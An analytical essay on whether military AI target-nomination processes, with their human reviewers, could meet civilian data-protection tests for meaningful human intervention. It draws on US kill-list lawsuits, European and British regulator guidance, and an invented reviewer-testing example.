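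Nasser did not appeal, and an American drone strike killed his son on 30 September 2011. In 2014 another judge dismissed the family's claim for damages because the law gave them no such remedy against the officials responsible.

Surrender is a limited way to contest being a target, because it could at least stop the strike. But al-Aulaqi could consider it only because journalists had reported that he was on a list. *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates’ Al-Aulaqi Decision* (2010), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that the president could avoid review of his power over any other American by staying silent. Surrender is also a lot to ask of someone whom software has confused with another man, since he would risk prison because of a rumour.

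Bates himself asked why the government needed a judge's approval to put an American abroad under electronic surveillance when, in its view, no judge could examine a decision to kill him. Judges approve such surveillance without warning the person, so the need for secrecy alone does not rule out outside review before a strike.

### The journalists who thought they were on the list

Ahmad Zaidan, a Syrian and Pakistani citizen, had worked for Al Jazeera for more than twenty years. Leaked slides published in 2015 showed that SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that searched phone data for al-Qaeda couriers, had picked him out. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist, reported on rebels in Syria and said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes there in the summer of 2016. The two men sued the US government in March 2017, claiming that it had put them on its "kill list". Their case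 went through four stages:

1. **June 2018:** In *Zaidan v. Trump*, a district judge dismissed Zaidan's claims because he could only speculate that a name flagged by SKYNET had reached the kill list. He did not appeal. She let Kareem pursue his constitutional claims, including his claim to notice and a chance to answer. She dismissed his claims that the listing was arbitrary or exceeded the government's powers, treating them as political questions.
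2. **September 2019:** The same judge dismissed the rest of Kareem's case after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which protects information whose disclosure would endanger national security. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kareem v. Haspel*, she wrote that perhaps no constitutional right was more essential than due process before the government takes a life. She still concluded that the case could not continue without risking secrets.
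3. **January 2021:** The D.C. Circuit's *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021) ended the case on a different ground. The appeal judges held that Kareem had no standing, because he had not plausibly shown that any of the five strikes was American and aimed at him. They did not rule on state secrets.
4. **November 2021:** The Supreme Court declined to hear the case and gave no reason, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* (2021).

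The D.C. Circuit's doubts about the evidence were reasonable. Syrian and Russian aircraft were also bombing in the area, and two of the strikes hit the offices of a news organisation that reported the rebels' views. The judges feared that accepting such evidence would allow anyone with a phone who had met militants and been near several explosions to sue. But only the government knew whether Kareem's name was on a list, which would have settled the matter.

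Zaidan had evidence that a program had flagged him, which most targets lack. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the flag could count as a decision if it largely determined what happened next. He would still have had to show that it did, and the evidence for that was secret too.

Secrets were also treated differently than in CK's case. The government gave the American judge classified statements, which she used to decide whether the case could proceed, not whether Kareem belonged on a list. Techdirt, a technology news site, noted that the court could instead have shared the information with lawyers who had security clearance.

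Relatives have fared no better. The bin Ali Jaber family, who sued Germany over Ramstein, also sued in the United States. According to Midpage's *Ali Jaber v. United States*, the court dismissed their claims because they challenged policy decisions it could not review.

### Who could speak for the target

A security-cleared advocate would substitute for the target's right to express a view and, if a judge or independent panel heard the argument, for the right to contest the decision. Britain already uses "special advocates" in some immigration and terrorism cases. They see the secret evidence and argue for the person concerned, but normally cannot discuss that evidence with him. A target's advocate could point out, for example, that the army had never confirmed who was using a phone.

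A target's advocate would mainly lack the client's own knowledge. A British special advocate can talk to the client before seeing the secret material, and the European Court of Human Rights requires that the client learn enough of the case to give useful instructions. A target's advocate would have no instructions, and so would not know, for example, that the target had sold his phone the week before.

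**An internal opponent** is an officer assigned to argue against each nomination. The opponent can stand in for the target's right to express a view, but not for the right to contest, because the opponent cannot overrule the commander. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments after the surprise attack of 1973, although that unit deals with broad judgements rather than individual names. If an opponent needed two hours per file, a weekly list of 200 names would take 400 hours, or ten officers working full time, which many armies could provide.

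An internal opponent, however, is not independent. Someone who depends on the commander for promotion may learn to raise only objections that are easy to answer. Such an opponent's review would not amount to judicial protection by the standard in *Kadi*, since even the UN's reconsideration procedure did not meet it.

### Correcting the data

The right of access lets people check that the data about them are correct, and a separate right lets them demand corrections. A person marked as a target never sees the entry, though they would most easily notice a mistake in it. An army could replace part of this protection by setting an expiry date for each flag, rechecking old entries and sending corrections to every ally that had copied the entries.

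Outsiders could supply some of the facts that a person marked as a target would use to contest it. A news organisation could register its reporters' phone numbers, for example, and the army could check them against its list without revealing any matches. The army would have to verify each registration, because fighters might pose as journalists. Registration would not guarantee protection either. Médecins Sans Frontières had given American forces the coordinates of its Kunduz hospital before they attacked it in 2015.

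### Investigation, payment and group complaints

After a strike, an investigation replaces the right to contest a decision that has already taken effect, and payment to the relatives replaces the GDPR's right to compensation. Human rights law already requires an investigation into some deaths. The person who was killed can no longer exercise either right.

Survivors can sometimes correct the record. Basim Razzo lost his wife and daughter in the 2015 strike on his family's home in Mosul. He later found the coalition's video of the strike online, with a caption that described the house as an Islamic State car-bomb facility. The United States offered him $15,000, which he refused, and the Netherlands eventually paid him compensation. He succeeded after years of effort and with help from journalists. Many families have neither the time nor the help. A payment without a finding of error also does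 not correct the data or the program behind the strike.

A group can complain in the individual's place. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations act for people who ask them to, and member states may let them act without being asked. In targeting, only the second option would help much. Two human rights groups brought the case that led to Israel's 2006 judgment on targeted killings. In the United States such a group would struggle, because courts have turned away people who sued for detainees they had never consulted, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted.

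A group could challenge the threshold for flagging people or the use of religion as a criterion, which a single family could hardly do. But it could not show that a particular man was innocent, because it would know no more about him than the advocate.

### Does the model collapse?

One conclusion is that the civilian model cannot work unless people can contest decisions. In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice required even laws that authorise automated decisions to let people challenge them. In CK's case, it added that these rights fall short of their purpose if people cannot understand a decision before they contest it. Mike also considers explanations insufficient without human oversight and a right to challenge. On this view, an army that reviews its own target nominations in secret has only internal quality control, which does not meet the civilian test.

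The other conclusion is that the reviewer must meet a stricter duty because the target cannot contest the decision. The structure of Article 22 gives this view some support. When a bank employee really makes the decision, the article does not apply, so the customer has no right under Article 22(3) to contest it. The right to contest is therefore a safeguard for decisions that lack meaningful human intervention, not part of the test for whether intervention is meaningful. An army could borrow that test, but unlike a bank, it could not let software decide and offer people a way to object.

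The bank's customer can still ask for her data, complain to a regulator or go to another lender, so a poor review may come to light. A target can do none of this, and the review before the strike may be his only protection. It would have to be better than a bank's, because the reviewer would also need to consider what the target would have said if he could contest the decision. For example, a journalist has an innocent reason to phone militants, as does a doctor who treats them, and a reviewer can often find out a man's job without contacting him.

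Some facts, such as the sale of a phone last week, may be impossible to discover this way. The evidence on automation bias also suggests that a stricter duty on paper will not by itself improve reviews. If the reviewer has only the program's pattern and no attack is imminent, a duty that made up for the man's inability to contest the nomination would require the reviewer to refuse it. An army could reasonably claim to have adapted the civilian model if it accepted those refusals, but not if it intended to strike on the pattern alone.

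## What a targeting process would have to show to pass the civilian test

An army that claims its officers really decide would have to show, for each approval process, that the reviewers can refuse a nomination, are competent to judge it, and have information beyond the score and enough time to use it. It would also have to show that their work affects the outcome, and keep records that prove all this. These requirements follow from the civilian criteria, which come mostly from European and British data protection guidance.

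### Authority to refuse

A written order that lets an officer strike out a name does not show that anyone could safely do so. Better evidence would be past refusals that stood, and what happened afterwards to the officers who made them. An inspector could also check whether refusing takes much more effort than approving, and whether rejected names reappear on the next day's list. If either is true, the authority to refuse is mostly nominal.

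The Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives an example from Poland's public employment services in its 2025 consultation draft. Staff could correct the profile that a program had produced for a jobseeker, but they rarely did. Their handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check their corrections and that they would have to explain them.

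In many headquarters, one officer reviews a nomination and another approves it. If the approving officer routinely overrides the reviewer's rejections without opening the file, the reviewer's careful work does not make the decision a human one.

### Competence

A training certificate shows only that a reviewer attended the course. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists better tests: whether the reviewer can predict how the output would change with different inputs, identify the inputs that mattered most, and recognise when the output might be wrong. A competent officer could explain, for example, that a man's score depends mainly on three phone calls, and that the program is often wrong in towns where many people share phones.

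The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, includes periodic tests in which staff decide without the program. If officers given a complete file but no score cannot tell a fighter from a bystander, they are unlikely to notice when the program's score is wrong. The Dutch authority accepts teams in which experts on the decision work with colleagues who understand the algorithm, so one person does not need both kinds of knowledge.

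### Information beyond the score

Under the ICO's guidance, if reviewers can use only the data that the program used, their review may not be meaningful, and the decision may count as solely automated. A targeting process would therefore need at least one independent source for each nomination, such as drone footage or a report from someone who knows the target. Several displays of the same phone data would count as one source. The process would also need a log showing that the officer opened the independent source before approving the nomination.

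The reviewer must also be able to understand the information in the time available. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The authority says the ship's screens did not clearly show how the aircraft was moving, so the crew had to compare figures by hand and do sums in their heads or on scrap paper.

### Time

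None of these regulators sets a minimum review time. The Dutch authority thinks the right amount depends on context and that decisions with milder consequences may need less. It suggests timing assessors as they work through several cases, with synthetic data if necessary. An army could similarly time its officers on old files, then compare the result with the time they get on an ordinary day.

The average time per file can be misleading. An officer who spends 45 minutes on one file and a minute on each of the next four averages almost ten minutes, although she has read only one of the five. The log therefore has to record the time spent on each file. The EDPS checklist also includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during reviews, and compulsory breaks for people who make high-stakes decisions.

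### Influence on the outcome

The Dutch authority treats the rate at which assessors reject a program's output as only a starting point for further investigation. It suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation introduces misleading data or false outputs to see whether assessors notice. The EDPS checklist has a similar exercise, with a record of how accurately and quickly staff respond each time. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, also lists mystery shopping as an option.

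An officer who approves most of the planted errors has little influence on the decision when the software is wrong. Testing with planted errors does not show whether the flag has a determining role, since officers might catch every error and still attack only people the software named.

### Records

Under the ICO's March 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, organisations should record how a person was involved in the decision. For a target nomination, the record should include what the officer opened and when, and her reasons for approving or rejecting the nomination. A log that contains only the time of the click, or the same pasted sentence for every approval, would suggest that the sign-off was nominal.

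The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst), which was responsible for the childcare benefits scandal, shows what happens without records of human review. It uses more than 100 tools to select people and businesses for checks. In August 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the responsible minister in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) that, according to the administration's own answers, some of these selections involved no human intervention and others might not have, but nobody knew. The Belastingdienst acknowledged that part of the criticism was that it had not yet been able to demonstrate meaningful intervention. An army that could not say who had checked its target nominations would be unable to demonstrate it either.

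### An invented shift of 100 nominations

In this invented example, two reviewers receive 100 nominations during a ten-hour shift. Together they have 1,200 minutes, or 12 per nomination, but a file takes 45 minutes to read. Each reviewer can read 13 files in a shift, so together they can properly check 26.

The army then holds a rehearsal. Over four practice shifts at the normal pace, the reviewers receive 400 files, and a separate team has planted errors in 40 of them, such as a phone the suspect had already sold. The reviewers reject 6 of these 40, or 15%. With so few planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 30% (the 95% confidence interval).

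If 10 of the 100 nominations on a real list are wrong, the reviewers would probably stop one or two of them. Even at the top of the range, they would stop only three.

The reviewers could have skimmed every file, or read some carefully and approved the rest unread, and only the reading times in the log would show which. For example, if they read 26 files perfectly and approved the other 74 unread, they would catch about 26% of the errors, which is within the range. A longer rehearsal with 200 planted errors and the same 15% detection rate would narrow the range to about 10% to 21%.

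The rejection rate in daily work could not have revealed any of this, because nobody knows at that point which nominations are wrong. Suppose that in the rehearsal the two reviewers also rejected 18 of the 360 sound files, or 5%. On a real list with 10 wrong names and 90 right ones, they would then reject about six names, one or two of them wrong and four or five right. A more careful team might also reject six names, all of them wrong.

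Both teams would reject 6% of the names, so an inspector who saw only that figure could not tell them apart. But the hurried reviewers would leave eight or nine wrong names among the 94 they approved, almost the same proportion as before the review, while the careful team would leave four.

The rehearsal tests only for errors that a reviewer could find in the file. Officers given mistaken intelligence, like those who approved the Mosul strike, could pass the civilian test and still approve a wrong target, because the test concerns only how they review. The two reviewers in the example would fail the civilian test even without a rehearsal, since nobody can consider all the relevant data in 12 minutes when the file takes 45 minutes to go through.

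An army whose reviewers caught all ten wrong names every day would pass the civilian test, but it should still ask why its program was wrong so often. In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is deficient and should not go into use until the risks have been dealt with.

### Why checking 26 is not enough

Under the ICO's draft guidance, occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. A person should apply the criteria to every decision, even if the army argues that its reviewers read the 26 most doubtful files and could safely skip the rest.

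The ICO found much the same problem among British employers who used software to score job applicants. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought the software only supported their decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated ones. In its case study, a recruiting manager had been taught to review every score, but she looked properly only at the "green" candidates and glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treated the red candidates' rejections as solely automated.

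In targeting, officers would probably skip reviewing the people with the highest scores, since those scores look the most certain. These are also the people the army is most likely to attack.

On the ICO's reasoning, the 26 decisions that followed a proper reading would be human, and the other 74 would be automated. To make every decision human, the army could limit the list to 26 names per shift or assign eight reviewers, who could read 104 files.

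### What failing the test would mean

In the EU, a public body whose review fails the civilian test normally needs a law that authorises it to make solely automated decisions and contains safeguards. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that Dutch officials could use software to select people for checks without a specific law if, among other conditions, meaningful human intervention followed. When it learned that this intervention was missing for some of the tax administration's tools, or that it was unknown whether it took place, it told the administration to test those tools against Article 22 and to consider whether it needed a specific law.

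Armed forces could not simply copy the legal consequence in European law, because a target cannot use the safeguards before a strike. As a military equivalent, a state could provide that an approval that fails the civilian test does not count as human intervention, and that the whole approval process then falls under the rules for autonomous weapons. Those rules would apply to a program that relied on 12-minute reviews, even though an officer approved each nomination.

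The process would then need a legal review, which Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. In the United States, it might also need approval from senior officials. According to the American defence website War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's directive requires two extra senior reviews for some autonomous weapons, one before acquisition and one before use. Officials can waive these reviews in some cases, and Human Rights Watch (2023) has urged the United States to limit waivers.

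This consequence would be milder than the European one. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, so senior officials could authorise the process with token reviewers or none. But the army would have to test and justify the program as a system that chooses targets, and it could no longer tell a court or parliament that an officer had decided every strike.

One difficulty with this solution is that autonomy is a matter of degree, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted benchmark for whether a system counts as a fully autonomous weapon. A fixed detection rate would be a somewhat arbitrary dividing line, and civilian law does not supply one. But a state need not settle what autonomy means before requiring that reviewers have enough time to read each file.

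The other is timing. Senior officials review a weapon before its first use, but human review of its targets can become nominal months later, when the daily list grows from 26 names to 100. In its older guidance, the ICO asks organisations to keep monitoring their reviewers. If the reviewers routinely agree with the program and cannot show that they assessed its output, the organisation may have to increase human scrutiny or adopt the safeguards for automated decisions. An army could similarly send a process back for senior review whenever the workload exceeds the level at which it tested its reviewers.

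### Whether any armed force tests its reviewers this way

No armed force appears to have published results from planting errors among its target nominations, though some may do this in secret. The experiment with West Point cadets was academic research and did not check officers at work.

The evidence on American programs is not encouraging. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the officials' uncertainty. The Pentagon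 division that helps teach staff its AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's software acquisition rules to a hypothetical targeting program. It finds that the rules include no fixed mechanism for verifying, before the project moves from planning to execution, that the program makes meaningful human oversight technically possible.

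### Speed

Commanders could object that these requirements cancel the software's main advantage, because a program that can produce 100 names is of little use if two officers can read only 26 files in a shift.

This is largely true, because under the civilian rule a heavy caseload does not excuse a hurried review. The program still saves analysts the time they would have spent searching for the names. Clearer files would also help. If a file took 20 minutes to read, the same two reviewers could check 60 files.

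When an attack is imminent and nobody has 20 minutes for a review, it would be more honest to class the process as automated and authorise it in advance for limited uses, as navies already do with ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles.

### Secrecy

Armed forces would be reluctant to disclose how well their officers review targets. A detection rate does not identify a source or a suspect, but an enemy could use the time spent on each file to estimate how many attacks a headquarters can approve in a day.

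The civilian rule does not require the records to be published, so an inspector with security clearance could examine them instead. The EDPS checklist suggests checking a fixed sample of the logs, for example 10%. In the invented shift, that would be ten files, which an inspector could reread in seven and a half hours. The inspector should not report to the commander whose process is under review, who may want a long list of targets.

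### Reviewers who reject for show

If officers know that inspectors count rejections, they may reject a few names each day to look independent. Planted errors alone would not expose this, because a reviewer who rejected 15% of all files at random would also catch about six of the 40 planted errors, the same number as the two reviewers in the example.

The random reviewer would reject about 54 of the 360 files without errors, whereas the two reviewers rejected 18. The army therefore has to count wrongly rejected files as well as detected errors, and compare the two rates. The rates are equal for the random reviewer and ten percentage points apart for the two reviewers, so the two reviewers show some judgement but not much.

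Reviewers may learn to recognise files planted with deliberate errors to test them, especially if the errors are crude. Real mistakes from past operations would be harder to spot. Mixing planted files into live work would make the test more realistic, but a planted file could lead to a real strike if nobody removed it in time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) would allow such tests only where they cannot affect individuals, which in targeting probably means separate rehearsals or invented people at invented addresses.

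The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that monitoring assessors may make them less willing to question an algorithm openly, and suggests that an organisation can prevent this through how it monitors them and explains the monitoring. To do so, an army could use test results to change workloads, screens and training before it considers disciplining anyone. In the invented shift, most of the blame would belong to whoever assigned 100 files to two people.
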